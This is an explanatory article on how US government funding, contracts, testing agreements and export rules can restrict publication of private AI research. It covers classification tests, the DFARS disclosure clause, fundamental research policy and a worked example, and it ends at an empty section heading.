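# Publication controls attached to government funding, contracts and testing agreements in AI research

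## How can working with the government bring private AI research under publication rules?

Publication controls are rules that require researchers to get approval, submit a draft or wait before publishing results, or to keep the results secret. US law has no general publication control for artificial intelligence (AI), so a private developer that pays for its own research may normally publish it without asking anyone. The controls come from disclosure terms in agreements with the government, made when an agency funds a project, hires the company, shares a laboratory or a test with it, or lets its employees see secrets.

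As a result, two identical papers can stand in different legal positions. Suppose a company finds a new way for language models to detect software flaws. If it did the work on its own budget, it can post the paper as soon as the paper is ready. If it did the same work under a defense contract that contains the DFARS clause *Disclosure of Information* (2016), it needs written approval from the contracting officer, the official who signs and administers the contract, even though nothing in the paper is secret. (DFARS is the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement, the source of standard clauses in US defense contracts.)

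Outside such agreements, officials mostly have to ask companies to cooperate. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help defeat encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause that work. It is unclear whether all of them did.

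### The test for classified information

Classification is the strictest control, and it depends on a link to the government. President Barack Obama set the current rules in *Executive Order 13526* (2009). An official may classify information only when four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify. The subject must fall within a list that includes cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems. The official must reasonably expect disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage. Finally, it must be information that "is owned by, produced by or for, or is under the control of" the US government.

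Much AI research could meet the conditions on subject and harm. A paper on automated code-breaking deals with cryptology, for example, and an official could easily describe the damage its disclosure would cause. But if a company did the work alone, with its own money and without government material, the research lacks the required link to the government and can't be classified, however dangerous it is. The order's definition of "information" repeats this test, so the limit applies throughout the order, not only to the initial decision to classify. Officials also may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. This rule probably protects little frontier AI research, since such a relation is rarely hard to argue.

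The order has 47 definitions, but it doesn't define "control" or what it means to produce information "for" the government. Control is harder to establish than ownership. If an agreement lets an agency veto the release of results, the agency could argue that it controls them, and the company could answer that a veto over one paper is not control of the knowledge in it.

The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012, revised January 2025) limits when department officials may classify independent research by a contractor or an individual. If the researcher had no access to classified information on the specific subject, officials may not classify the result unless the government first acquires a proprietary interest in it or the researcher asks for classification. A researcher who believes that a result may need protection must guard it and submit it for a decision. Even then, the result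 stays unclassified if the researcher refuses to go through security clearance and the government acquires no proprietary interest.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* section has a separate rule for contractors who handle secrets, covering information they originate outside a classified contract. This information can be classified only if it incorporates secrets to which the contractor already had access and passes the test of government ownership, production or control. Under the manual, the government could buy an interest in a wholly independent discovery and then classify it, but the contractor rule, read literally, would also require earlier access to secrets. Neither covers a company that has seen no secrets, sells the government no interest and asks for no protection.

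Government funding can bring private research under classification rules, as in a NASA rule that LegalFix reproduces as *Proprietary information*. If NASA agrees to support a company's research proposal, its staff assess the proposal against the classification criteria. If NASA declines but thinks the content is sensitive, staff normally explain why safeguards would be appropriate and tell the company to treat the proposal as a secret until another interested agency gives an advisory opinion. According to the CustomsMobile copy of the rule (1979), if staff can't identify such an agency, they tell the company that NASA has no jurisdiction to classify the proposal and that the company should send the material to the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system.

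Two sets of federal rules can apply to private work even without an agreement with the government. Under the atomic energy provisions of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify nuclear information that a private organization produced. Under the Patent Secrecy Act of 1952, officials such as the Secretary of Defense may find that granting a patent would harm national security, which can lead to a secrecy order on the application.

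### The test for controlled unclassified information

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below classified information and covers what a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. An agency's general discretion to run its own affairs does not count as such a law. The test in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) resembles the one for classified information. It includes information that the government creates or possesses, or that someone else creates or possesses on the government's behalf. It excludes information that a private body keeps in its own systems, unless the information came from an agency or someone created or held it for one.

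The word "possesses" makes this test wider in one respect. When a developer gives an agency an unpublished safety evaluation, the agency possesses a copy, which can become CUI if a law permits agencies to protect such material. On the most natural reading, the developer's own copy does not become CUI, so the developer can still publish the evaluation even though agency staff may have to keep it confidential.

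The CUI regulation also binds outsiders only indirectly, through the agreements they sign, which can be contracts, grants, licenses or even memoranda of understanding. It does not bind a company that has signed no such agreement.

### What an agreement adds

The classification and CUI tests both concern the status of information, but a company can also agree to withhold material that no official could classify or designate as CUI. The defense disclosure clause, for example, covers any unclassified information about the contract or a related program. Researchers who have concluded that a result is neither classified nor CUI therefore still have to check what agreements their employer signed.

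Classified information stays classified in every document that repeats it, whoever writes the document, whereas a promise binds only the people or bodies that made it and any subcontractors who accept the same term from them. Contract lawyers call this extension to subcontractors "flow-down."

### The types of agreement

Under the United States Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021), an agency uses a procurement contract mainly to buy goods or services for the government's direct benefit or use. Research bought this way is almost by definition "produced for" the government, so it can be classified if it also meets the conditions on subject and harm.

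A grant transfers money or something else of value to a recipient for a public purpose, and the agency expects no substantial involvement in the work. If the agency does expect substantial involvement, it should use a cooperative agreement instead. A university laboratory with a grant is working more for a public purpose than for the agency, so its results fit the words "produced for" poorly. They can still be classified, however. Under Obama's order, a grantee or contractor who originates information that seems to need classification must protect it and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

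Other transaction agreements are defense research or prototype agreements outside the ordinary procurement system. They are exempt from many procurement laws but not from national security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). They matter for AI because they can make it easier for companies that do not usually sell to the military to work with it. The number of such actions the Pentagon recorded rose from 496 in fiscal year 2017 to 4,391 in fiscal year 2022. Officials do not build these agreements from standardized federal terms, according to *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress, so the disclosure clause is not included automatically. A company may negotiate a lighter clause, accept the same wording or end up with a stricter clause, so its obligations depend on the signed text. A prototype that a company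 builds to meet a military need can still count as "produced for" the government.

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) joins a federal laboratory with an outside partner. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise, but the government gives the partner no money. A single CRADA project can produce both government and private information, because federal scientists write some of it and the partner's employees write the rest. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a looser arrangement, a written statement of how two bodies will work together that often has no legal force.

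Joint testing of AI models can take place under either a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) or a memorandum of understanding (MOU). In both cases, a report that CAISI staff write after testing a model is government work, and that link to government can bring it under publication rules. The developer's model, its training methods and the tests it ran for itself remain private unless the developer did the work for the agency, gave the agency rights over it, or built it on secrets that the government testers supplied.

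An individual nondisclosure agreement binds the person who signs it rather than their employer. Under Obama's order, people may see classified information only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed such an agreement, and they need the information for official work. The Pentagon usually uses a form called SF 312, which it keeps for 50 years after signature. Access to secrets affects later private work in a way that funding does not, because anyone who paraphrases or restates a secret in a new document has produced classified text, no matter who paid for the writing. An engineer who once measured models against a classified set of cyberattack methods, and who later designs a similar test at a private laboratory, has to keep the classified material out of the new test.

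### Four strengths of control

Agreements differ in how much control they give the agency over publication. Under a notice term, the researcher tells the agency that a paper is coming, and the agency can object but cannot stop it. Under a review term with a time limit, the researcher must submit the draft, and the agency has a set number of days to look for protected information. After that, the researcher may publish everything except what another rule protects. A delay term lets the agency hold the paper back for a fixed time, often so that someone can file a patent application first. Under prior approval, the researcher cannot publish until an official approves the paper.

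Time-limited review and prior approval are easy to confuse because both may specify a number of days. The defense clause requires a contractor to request approval at least ten business days before release, but it sets no deadline for the officer's answer, so a contractor who has heard nothing after ten days still does not have permission.

The consequences of a breach also depend on the kind of duty. Breaking a promise about unclassified results usually leads to a contract dispute. Contractors and grantees who disclose properly classified information, even through negligence, can face sanctions that include losing access to classified information. For a company with a large classified business, losing that access may be worse than paying damages. Individuals also risk losing their profits from publication, since the Supreme Court held in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that the government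 could take a former CIA officer's profits from a book he had not submitted for review.

The table gives the usual pattern for each route; the signed terms can depart from it.

| Route | Who is bound | What information is covered | Who decides | Usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense procurement contract with the disclosure clause | The contractor and, through flow-down, its subcontractors | Unclassified information about the contract or a related program, unless it is already public or the officer has ruled the project fundamental research (research open to free publication) | The contracting officer | Ordinary contract remedies; the clause sets no penalty of its own |
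| CUI terms in any agreement | The body that signed | Information from an agency, or created or held for one, that a law, regulation or government-wide policy lets agencies protect | The agency that designates the information | Remedies in the agreement, plus any penalty in the law behind the protection |
| Grant or cooperative agreement | The university, company or other recipient | Whatever the award terms list | The awarding agency | Withheld payments or an end to the award |
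| Other transaction agreement | The parties that signed | Whatever the parties negotiated | Usually the agreements officer, who administers it | Remedies that the parties negotiated |
| CRADA | The federal laboratory and its partner | Joint results and confidential information that the parties exchange | The laboratory and the partner, under the agreed terms | Contract remedies or an end to the project |
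| AI testing agreement or MOU | The developer and the testing body | Information that the parties agree to keep confidential | The parties, under the agreed text | Often nothing that a court would enforce; the cooperation may end |
| Individual nondisclosure agreement | The person who signed, including after leaving the job | Classified information, and drafts that might contain it | The agency that gave access | Loss of access, loss of profits or, in serious cases, prosecution |

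## What must a defense contractor clear before publishing?

Under the disclosure clause, DFARS 252.204-7000, a defense contractor needs written approval to publish any unclassified information about its contract or a related program, however harmless, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has found in writing that the project is fundamental research. A blog post about a minor software fix needs the same approval as a paper on the weaknesses of a military targeting model.

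### Which contracts contain the clause

Only some defense contracts contain the clause. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), contracting officers must include it when the contractor will see or produce unclassified information that "may be sensitive and inappropriate for release to the public." (With a class deviation, contracting officers are instructed to use text that differs from the published regulations. The Department of Defense has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025.) The officer has to judge before the work starts whether sensitive information might turn up, and a cautious officer could justify the clause for most military AI research.

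The disclosure clause probably does not apply to sales of ordinary commercial software. The deviation expressly extends many other clauses, including those on cybersecurity and Chinese military companies, to purchases of commercial products and services, but its instruction for the disclosure clause has no such wording. A developer that sells the Pentagon standard access to a chatbot may therefore never sign the clause, though it probably would if it took a research contract to adapt the model for intelligence analysts.

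The 2026 overhaul of the defense regulations left the disclosure clause's number, October 2016 date and duties unchanged, but moved the instruction to officers from part 204 to section 240.372-3(a). The Department of War issued the original deviation on December 18, 2025, according to its *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, and made it effective on February 1, 2026. The department revised the deviation on June 29 and again in July. The July revision dealt with a court order about the Chinese company Alibaba and the suspension of a planned step in cybersecurity certification, neither of which affects the disclosure clause. The deviation stays in force until the department withdraws it or writes it into the permanent regulations.

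Other clauses did get new numbers, which can mislead anyone who searches a contract by the old ones. For example, JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* reports that the clause on cybersecurity assessments changed from 252.204-7020 to 252.240-7997. More changes may come. Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors’ Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul* reports that on February 13, 2026, Michael Duffey, the under secretary responsible for acquisition, invited contractors to recommend substantive changes as the department moved from temporary deviations to formal rulemaking.

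### What counts as a release

Paragraph (a) of the clause prohibits release to anyone outside the contractor's organization, which is much broader than a ban on publication. Read literally, it covers a draft that an engineer emails to a university co-author, a submission to anonymous conference reviewers and a slide shown to a possible investor. It applies to any medium, so although its examples are film, tape and documents, it also covers source code, model weights and a dataset on a public website.

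The clause covers only information pertaining to "any part of this contract or any program related to this contract," but it defines neither "pertaining to" nor "program." A company that builds one component of a larger military system therefore needs approval to discuss the rest of the system too, even if it learned about the rest in conversation at a meeting. The clause also has no end date, so a company would be unwise to assume that the duty to get approval ends with the contract.

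Another standard clause, 252.204-7003, affects papers written with military colleagues. It goes into all defense contracts under the deviation and bars a contractor from using its own confidentiality procedures to take control of work by Defense Department employees or members of the armed forces. If an Army engineer visiting the company writes part of the analysis, the company can't treat that part as its own to release.

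### When a company can publish without approval

The clause allows release without approval if the information is "otherwise in the public domain" before the release date. "Public domain" here most naturally means publicly available, not free of copyright. "Otherwise" suggests that the information must have become public by some other route, so a contractor could not post a result without permission and then rely on its own post. The exception covers only the information that is already public. If the Army has announced that it is testing a model for sorting drone images, the contractor may repeat that but may not add the model's error rate.

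Fundamental research is also exempt, but only if the contracting activity (the military office buying the work) has scoped and negotiated the project with the contractor and whoever will perform the research, and the contracting officer has determined in writing that the work is fundamental research. The researchers' own view that their work is basic science does not exempt it. The exemption has narrowed since the August 2013 version of the DFARS clause, which covered projects scoped and negotiated in this way. The 2016 version also requires that the project involve no covered defense information, a category of controlled unclassified information linked to a defense contract.

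In every other case, the company needs written approval from the contracting officer. A program manager's spoken approval at a meeting is not enough. Having a military scientist as a coauthor is not enough either, unless that scientist also holds the contracting officer's authority.

### How a request reaches the contracting officer

The author normally gives the draft to the company's contracts office, which sends the request. Paragraph (b) requires the request to identify the specific information, the medium and the purpose of the release. For an AI paper, a title and abstract would rarely be specific enough. The company would do better to send the whole manuscript, including figures and appendices, along with any code or data the company plans to post, because approval of a paper may not cover a code repository that the officer never saw.

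The ten-business-day lead time binds the company but not the officer. The clause also gives the officer no standard for the decision. It does not require the officer to identify a harm, give reasons or approve a harmless paper.

Paragraph (c) is the flow-down requirement. Each subcontract must include the restriction and paragraph (c) itself, so the restriction also applies to subcontractors of subcontractors. A subcontractor must send its request to publish through the prime contractor, the company that holds the contract with the government. If an AI company hires a university laboratory to run some of its tests, for example, the laboratory can't send its request directly to the Pentagon, and the company will see the draft first. The clause doesn't give the company a veto, but it sets no deadline for forwarding the request, so the university should negotiate a deadline in the subcontract.

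Few companies appear to use this procedure. In a notice of May 29, 2026, the department proposed to keep collecting these requests for another three years. It estimated that 280 respondents would submit about 415 responses a year, at an average of three hours each, according to PolicyRisk's *Defense Department Extends Administrative Data Collection Again* (2026), a summary of the Federal Register notice. By comparison, PolicyRisk reports that more than 39,000 companies answer the department's questions about foreign purchases.

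It is not clear from the estimate why the number is so low. Most contractors make products and have little to publish, and some research is exempt. Some companies may also publish without asking for approval, or decide that a paper is not worth the trouble. The three hours cover the contractor's paperwork but not the wait for an answer, and the figures do not include how many requests officers refuse.

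### The Pentagon's security review

The clause mentions only the contracting officer, but the officer often needs advice. The program office, which manages the technical work, knows which details would help an adversary. Military services and defense agencies have their own public affairs and security reviewers. Some material goes on to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, which handles cases that matter beyond a single program.

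Department of Defense Instruction 5230.29 lists what should go to that office, including material that could attract national or international interest, and technical data that may be militarily critical when nobody has yet decided how widely it may circulate. A frontier AI company's paper on military uses of its models could easily meet either description. The government sponsor usually submits the paper with DD Form 1910, a clearance request form. Reviewers look for classified information, controlled unclassified information and export-controlled technical data. They also check whether the text conflicts with official policy, but they do not judge whether the science is right.

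The review office may clear the paper, clear it with required changes or refuse clearance. Clearance means that the department has no security or policy objection, but the clause separately requires the contracting officer's approval. A careful company therefore waits for the officer's letter even after the review office returns a stamped copy. It also keeps the exact version that the reviewers saw, because the clearance doesn't cover later additions.

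### Distribution statements

The Department of Defense (DoD) uses distribution statements to show who may receive a technical document. The office responsible for the document chooses the statement under DoD Instruction 5230.24, and only Distribution Statement A allows publication.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone; the department has approved public release |
| B | US government agencies |
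| C | US government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Department of Defense and its US contractors |
| E | Offices within the Department of Defense |
| F | Only those whom the responsible office or a higher authority approves |

Statement A records a decision that officials have already made, so an author can't make a paper public just by adding the statement to it. Under the Department of War deviation, technical information with a military or space application counts as "controlled technical information" if it would meet the criteria for any of Statements B through F. The deviation's examples of technical information include datasets, studies, executable code and source code, so the category can cover most of what an AI team produces. The category excludes information that is lawfully available to the public without restrictions.

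### What a company can do after a refusal

The disclosure clause has no appeal procedure of its own, so a company has to use the general ones. It can start by asking the officer which passages caused the problem and offering a version without them. If the security review office objected, the submitter can appeal within the department by asking in writing for a new decision and giving reasons.

For a procurement contract, the company can also file a formal claim over the disagreement under the Contract Disputes Act. It must ask the contracting officer for a final decision on what the contract means, since a request to publish is not itself a claim. If the officer decides against it, the company has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. A subcontractor normally has no contract with the government, so it must persuade the prime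 contractor to bring the claim for it.

A company using these routes has a reasonable case if it argues that the information is unrelated to the contract, because that depends on what the text means. Its case is weaker if it accepts that the clause applies but argues that the officer should have approved publication. The clause sets no standard for that decision, so the company would probably have to show bad faith or an abuse of discretion. The company can't safely publish while the dispute continues, and a conference deadline will usually pass long before a ruling.

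### What a breach can cost

A contractor that breaches clause 252.204-7009 of the deviation, which covers information from other companies' reports of cyberattacks, may face criminal, civil, administrative and contractual action, and the company that reported the attack can sue. The disclosure clause has no such provision, so a contractor that breaches it faces the ordinary consequences of breaching a government contract.

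The officer can record the breach in the contractor's performance evaluation, which other agencies consult when they award contracts. In a serious case the officer may terminate the contract for default and seek damages, although the government would struggle to quantify the harm from the release of unclassified research. An agency can also debar a company that willfully broke the terms of a government contract, which shuts it out of new contracts across the federal government, usually for no more than three years. Debarment is unlikely over one careless blog post. If the paper also contains classified or export-controlled information, the laws that protect that information carry their own penalties, including prison.

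### Classified contracts

A stricter rule applies when the work requires access to secrets. Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the operating manual for contractors that handle classified information, bars a contractor from publicly disclosing any information about a classified contract, even unclassified information, without prior review and clearance. A company can't avoid review by removing every secret from a paper, because the reviewers also want to check whether the harmless parts reveal something when combined.

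The instructions for a particular contract are on form DD 254, the security specification the government attaches to the contract. The form lists the classified access the work requires, and its public release section specifies where the contractor must send proposed publications. Prime contractors prepare a similar form for subcontractors that need classified access.

Part 117 lets a company disclose without review that it has won a contract, the general subject of the work and the type of contract, unless the agency forbids it. But unlike the disclosure clause, Part 117 has no exception for fundamental research. Public availability is also a much weaker defense, because a leak does not declassify information, so an engineer who finds a classified performance figure in a newspaper still can't confirm it in a paper.

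### Prototype agreements with AI companies

The largest AI developers may have different publication terms. In June and July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The department described OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction agreement, and Anthropic described its own the same way. These terms therefore depend on what each company negotiated.

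The award announcements described the funding and general purposes but not the publication terms, so they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic must get the department's approval before publishing, submit drafts for a fixed review period, or only notify it. A company with a strong bargaining position might ask for a deadline after which it can publish if the department hasn't responded, or for a list of its existing research that the agreement doesn't cover. The department might answer that it needs to check any description of how military users test a model before the company publishes it.

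Even with negotiated terms, a company that needs access to secrets will face a public-release review. If a prototype succeeds, the department may award a follow-on production contract. If that is an ordinary procurement contract, it may contain the standard disclosure clause, and researchers would have to learn a new procedure. The Contract Disputes Act covers procurement contracts, so under an other transaction agreement the company depends mainly on the dispute procedure it negotiated.

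### An example: one paper from two projects

Suppose a company wants to publish a paper on robustness, a model's ability to keep working when its inputs are noisy or tampered with. Between February and August 2025, its researchers developed a testing method with the company's own money, using public models and data. They wrote an internal report but did not publish it. On October 1, 2025, the company started work on an Army contract that contains the disclosure clause. While using the method to test a model that sorts drone images, it found an improvement to the method. By December 2026, it has a draft that describes the original method, results on public data, the improvement and the Army tests.

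The Army tests plainly pertain to the contract, and so does the improvement, because the company discovered it while doing the contract work. The improvement would still pertain to the contract if the company deleted the word "Army", even if it is general mathematics that would work equally well on everyday photographs.

It is less clear whether the company needs approval to publish the original method. The clause covers information that pertains to the contract, and it has no exception for earlier or privately funded research. An officer could argue that a description of the method pertains to the contract because the Army tests relied on it. The company could reply that the method existed before the contract and that describing it reveals nothing about the Army's work. The company has the better argument, provided that the paper presents the method as it stood in August 2025. A sentence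 saying that the Army now uses the method would need approval. If the company had posted its report before October 2025, the method would have been in the public domain and the company could describe it without approval.

Good records make the company's argument much easier to prove. Dated code and reports show what it knew before the contract began. Separate project accounts, computing budgets and data storage show that later private work did not use the Army's money or data. Separate staff help too, although a small laboratory may not have enough people. None of this creates an exemption, but it lets the officer check the company's account. The records are most useful before signing, when the company can ask the officer to accept a written list of existing research that the clause will not cover.

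The company decides to split the draft into two papers and post both on Friday, January 29, 2027. Ten business days earlier, excluding the federal holiday on January 18, is Thursday, January 14. The company submits its request on Monday, January 4, because the officer may need to consult the security review office. The company asks for approval of the paper on the improvement and the Army tests. It also encloses the paper on the original method, with the 2025 records, and asks the officer to confirm in writing that the clause does not cover that paper.

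On January 20 the officer confirms this, and the company posts the paper on the original method as planned. The other paper has to wait because no answer has come by January 29. On February 12 the officer approves it on condition that the company removes two figures showing which weather conditions confuse the Army's model. The company removes them and posts the paper that afternoon. In March a conference reviewer asks for the error rates behind the missing figures. The company needs a new approval before it can answer, even privately, because the reviewer is outside its organization.

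## When is government-funded research free to publish?

Government-funded researchers can normally publish without permission if their work counts as fundamental research, nobody has classified it, and neither a statute nor the award terms restrict it. Most civilian science grants work this way. Under a defense contract with the disclosure clause, researchers also need the contracting officer's written finding that the project is fundamental research. If a researcher lets a sponsor veto a paper, export controls can apply to the unpublished results, and a foreign colleague in the same laboratory may need a license to see them.

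### The 1985 directive

President Ronald Reagan set the policy in 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Officials worried that the Soviet Union and its allies were acquiring American technology for their militaries. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson of Cornell University, had found that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union, but universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The directive drew on that finding and on the view that American science needs a free exchange of ideas.

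The directive defines fundamental research as basic or applied work in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community." The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design, production and product use. It has no exception for dangerous subjects, so a study of how language models find software flaws can qualify even if attackers could use it, as long as scientists ordinarily publish such work.

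If national security requires control over research results, the agency must classify them. It must decide whether to classify before making the award and review its awards periodically afterwards. If it leaves a project unclassified, it may not restrict the reporting of results just because they look sensitive. The only exception is for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes," such as the export control laws.

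NSDD-189 is still in force. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, confirmed this in a November 2001 letter, and the law firm Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) calls it "still-current." But it is an instruction to agencies and gives researchers no obvious right to sue. A university that signs an award with an improper restriction has still made a contract, so it should object before signing. The directive also covers federally funded work at "colleges, universities, and laboratories" but doesn't specify whether a company's laboratory counts.

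### The Carter memorandum

Agencies did not always follow the directive. In 2003 and 2004 the Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, which represents universities on federal award rules, asked 20 universities to report "troublesome clauses" in their research awards. The universities reported 138 clauses over about six months, including terms that required a sponsor's approval to publish or restricted the use of foreign researchers. They negotiated some away and accepted others. A repeat survey in 2007–08 found that the problem persisted.

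The sample was small and not random, so the surveys can't show what share of all awards had such terms. They are also old, and there appears to be no comparable newer count. AAU says it has since run two surveys with the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU), but these covered how universities deal with foreign threats, not which clauses they had to accept.

The National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academies, raised a related complaint in its *Assessment of Department of Defense Basic Research* (2005). Its committee concluded that when the Pentagon's basic research was put under export controls, it no longer counted as basic research under NSDD-189, and that the controls threatened its openness at universities. The committee wanted the Pentagon to recognize the directive in its agreements with universities.

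The Pentagon restated the policy in June 2008 and again on May 24, 2010, when Ashton Carter, then the under secretary responsible for acquisition, signed *Fundamental Research* (2010). He told officials not to restrict unclassified fundamental research or manage it in a way that made it subject to export controls, publication restrictions or limits on foreign researchers. Exceptions were to be extremely rare and needed approval from senior managers.

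Carter's memorandum also gave officials a simpler test than NSDD-189, based on the type of funding and where the research is done. The Pentagon divides its research budget into numbered activities, from basic research to the development of finished systems.

| Type of defense funding | Who does the work | Default under the memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (budget activity 1) | A university or a company | Fundamental research |
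| Applied research (budget activity 2) | A university, on campus | Fundamental research, with rare exceptions |
| Applied research (budget activity 2) | A company, or a university off campus | No default |
| Later development (budget activity 3 and above) | Anyone | No default, but officials may choose to leave the work unrestricted |

The exception for applied research on campus covers only work that is highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems, or manufacturing technologies that are unique and critical to defense. The parties must also have recorded the restrictions in the contract or grant. An official who becomes concerned about a project halfway through therefore can't rely on the exception unless the agreement already contains the restrictions.

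Carter's memorandum protects researchers less than NSDD-189 does in one respect, because its exception covers restrictions in "statutes, regulations, or executive orders" and not only those in statutes. Agencies can write regulations without a new act of Congress, so the wider exception gives them more room to add controls. The rules on controlled unclassified information, for example, rest on an executive order and a regulation.

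### How a project gets a written determination

The disclosure clause refers by name to NSDD-189 and to the 2008 and 2010 memoranda, so they supply the standard for the contracting officer's decision. Most of the work comes before the contract starts:

1. The program manager identifies work that is likely to be fundamental before the agency invites proposals. The invitation should tell applicants that the agency expects fundamental research, and it should include any publication restriction or security review that the agency plans to impose.
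2. The applicant describes a project that needs no covered defense information and asks for a determination in its proposal. If only part of the work is open, it can propose that part as a separate project.
3. After the parties have negotiated the scope, the contracting officer records the determination in writing, as the disclosure clause requires.
4. The program manager and the researchers watch for changes in the work. If a team that has been studying model robustness on public images starts testing a classified sensor, the original determination will not safely cover the new tests.

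When a university works under a company's defense contract, its part of the work can be judged separately. Under Carter's memorandum, the company and the university first determine that the subcontracted work is fundamental, and the contracting component certifies it. The restrictions on the company then should not flow down to the university, so a university laboratory that runs tests for an AI company no longer has to send every draft through the company to the Pentagon.

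The Pentagon now also reviews the foreign ties of people who propose fundamental research. On March 9, 2026, it released a new decision matrix, a table of risk factors that its components must use in these reviews. According to Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), the reviews cover projects selected for possible grants, contracts or other transactions. The results help determine whether a team gets the money and on what conditions. Passing the review does not count as a determination that the research is fundamental, so a contractor bound by the disclosure clause still needs the officer's letter.

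### How a sponsor's veto can trigger export controls

The Commerce Department's export rules cover dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. They can require a license to send this technology abroad or to share it with a foreign national inside the United States, even in a laboratory conversation. Lawyers call this kind of domestic sharing a "deemed export."

Section 734.8 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations exempts technology and software from export controls if they come from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish them. As Mayer Brown notes, the section's definition of fundamental research covers only research for which "the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons." Both this definition and the one in NSDD-189 depend on whether scientists ordinarily publish results of that type, but NSDD-189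 has no condition about restrictions the researchers have accepted.

A laboratory can apply the export rule in this order:

1. It checks whether its researchers are free to publish. If a sponsor can refuse permission, the results do not count as "intended to be published," even if the sponsor has never refused.
2. If the sponsor only has a right to review drafts, the laboratory checks the purpose. The exemption survives a review solely to protect patent rights, provided that it delays publication only temporarily. It also survives a review solely to stop the paper from revealing proprietary information that the sponsor supplied. The rule sets no maximum number of days.
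3. If the exemption doesn't apply, the laboratory checks the technology against the department's control list. Many general machine learning methods need no license for most countries, so losing the exemption does not by itself make sharing illegal.
4. If the technology is on the list, the need for a license can depend on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the planned use.
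5. If the sponsor later gives up its veto, or the restriction expires, the results can qualify for the exemption again.

Suppose a company pays a university to develop navigation software for underwater robots, and a doctoral student from China works on the project. The contract gives the company 30 days to review papers for patentable inventions and its own trade secrets. The student can see all the results. In the next contract, the company replaces the 30-day review with a requirement for its written consent to publish. If the software is on the control list, the university may now need a license before the student sees new results, even if the company plans to approve every paper.

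The exemption covers the results of the research but not all of its inputs. If the company lends the university a controlled sensor design, the design stays controlled, and the student may need a license to study it even under the first contract.

Research subject to government review is harder to classify. Under a note to the rule, research counts as intended to be published if the researchers voluntarily submit it to US government prepublication review and follow any resulting controls. A defense contractor could argue that its review is voluntary because nobody forced it to accept the disclosure clause. That argument is risky, since the clause lets the officer refuse permission altogether. A written determination that the project is fundamental research avoids the problem, because the contractor no longer needs the officer's approval.

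The State Department's arms export rules have a separate exemption for fundamental research, at section 120.34 of title 22, but it covers only research at accredited US institutions of higher learning. A university loses the exemption if the research is government-funded and carries specific controls on access and dissemination, or if the university accepts other restrictions on publication. A company can't use the exemption, even if it publishes openly.

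Because of these rules, universities often refuse terms that a company would readily accept. According to Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), NSDD-189 is meant to keep the conduct and results of fundamental research free of deemed-export restrictions. A publication veto that seems harmless to a sponsor could force a university to check the nationality of every student on a project.

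### Can an AI company that publishes selectively qualify?

Some of an AI company's research can probably qualify as fundamental. The Commerce Department's exemption does not require the work to be done at a university, and Carter's memorandum expressly includes basic research by industry. But frontier AI companies keep some results secret for commercial or safety reasons, so a company can't treat all of its research as fundamental just because it often publishes papers.

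The company has the best case if it decides at the start of a project that the researchers may publish the results, and then leaves them free to do so. A patent check would not weaken that case. The company's case is much weaker if managers wait to see the results before deciding, because the researchers then need its permission to publish, and it may refuse to protect its products. That looks like a proprietary restriction, even though no outside sponsor imposed it.

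If a company decides to keep technology from its research restricted or proprietary, the technology becomes subject to the export rules. The exemption applies only "to the extent" that researchers are free to publish, so a company can split a project. If it publishes a new training method but withholds the data recipe and the model weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), only the method can qualify. Any part of a biology paper withheld because it might help an attacker probably doesn't qualify either, since the company has restricted it for something close to a national security reason.

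A separate exemption for published material generally applies once the company makes technology or software freely available to the public, with special conditions for some encryption software. The fundamental research exemption therefore matters most in the months before publication, when foreign employees and outside collaborators are working on the results. A company unsure whether it will publish should check the control list during those months.

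If the Pentagon pays a company from its basic research budget, Carter's default favors the company. The default probably does not cover the large AI prototype agreements of 2025, because prototypes usually belong to later stages of development. A company with such an agreement could still negotiate a separate open project, such as a study of evaluation methods on public data, and ask for a written determination or an equivalent term for it.

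### The 2026 restrictions on fundamental research

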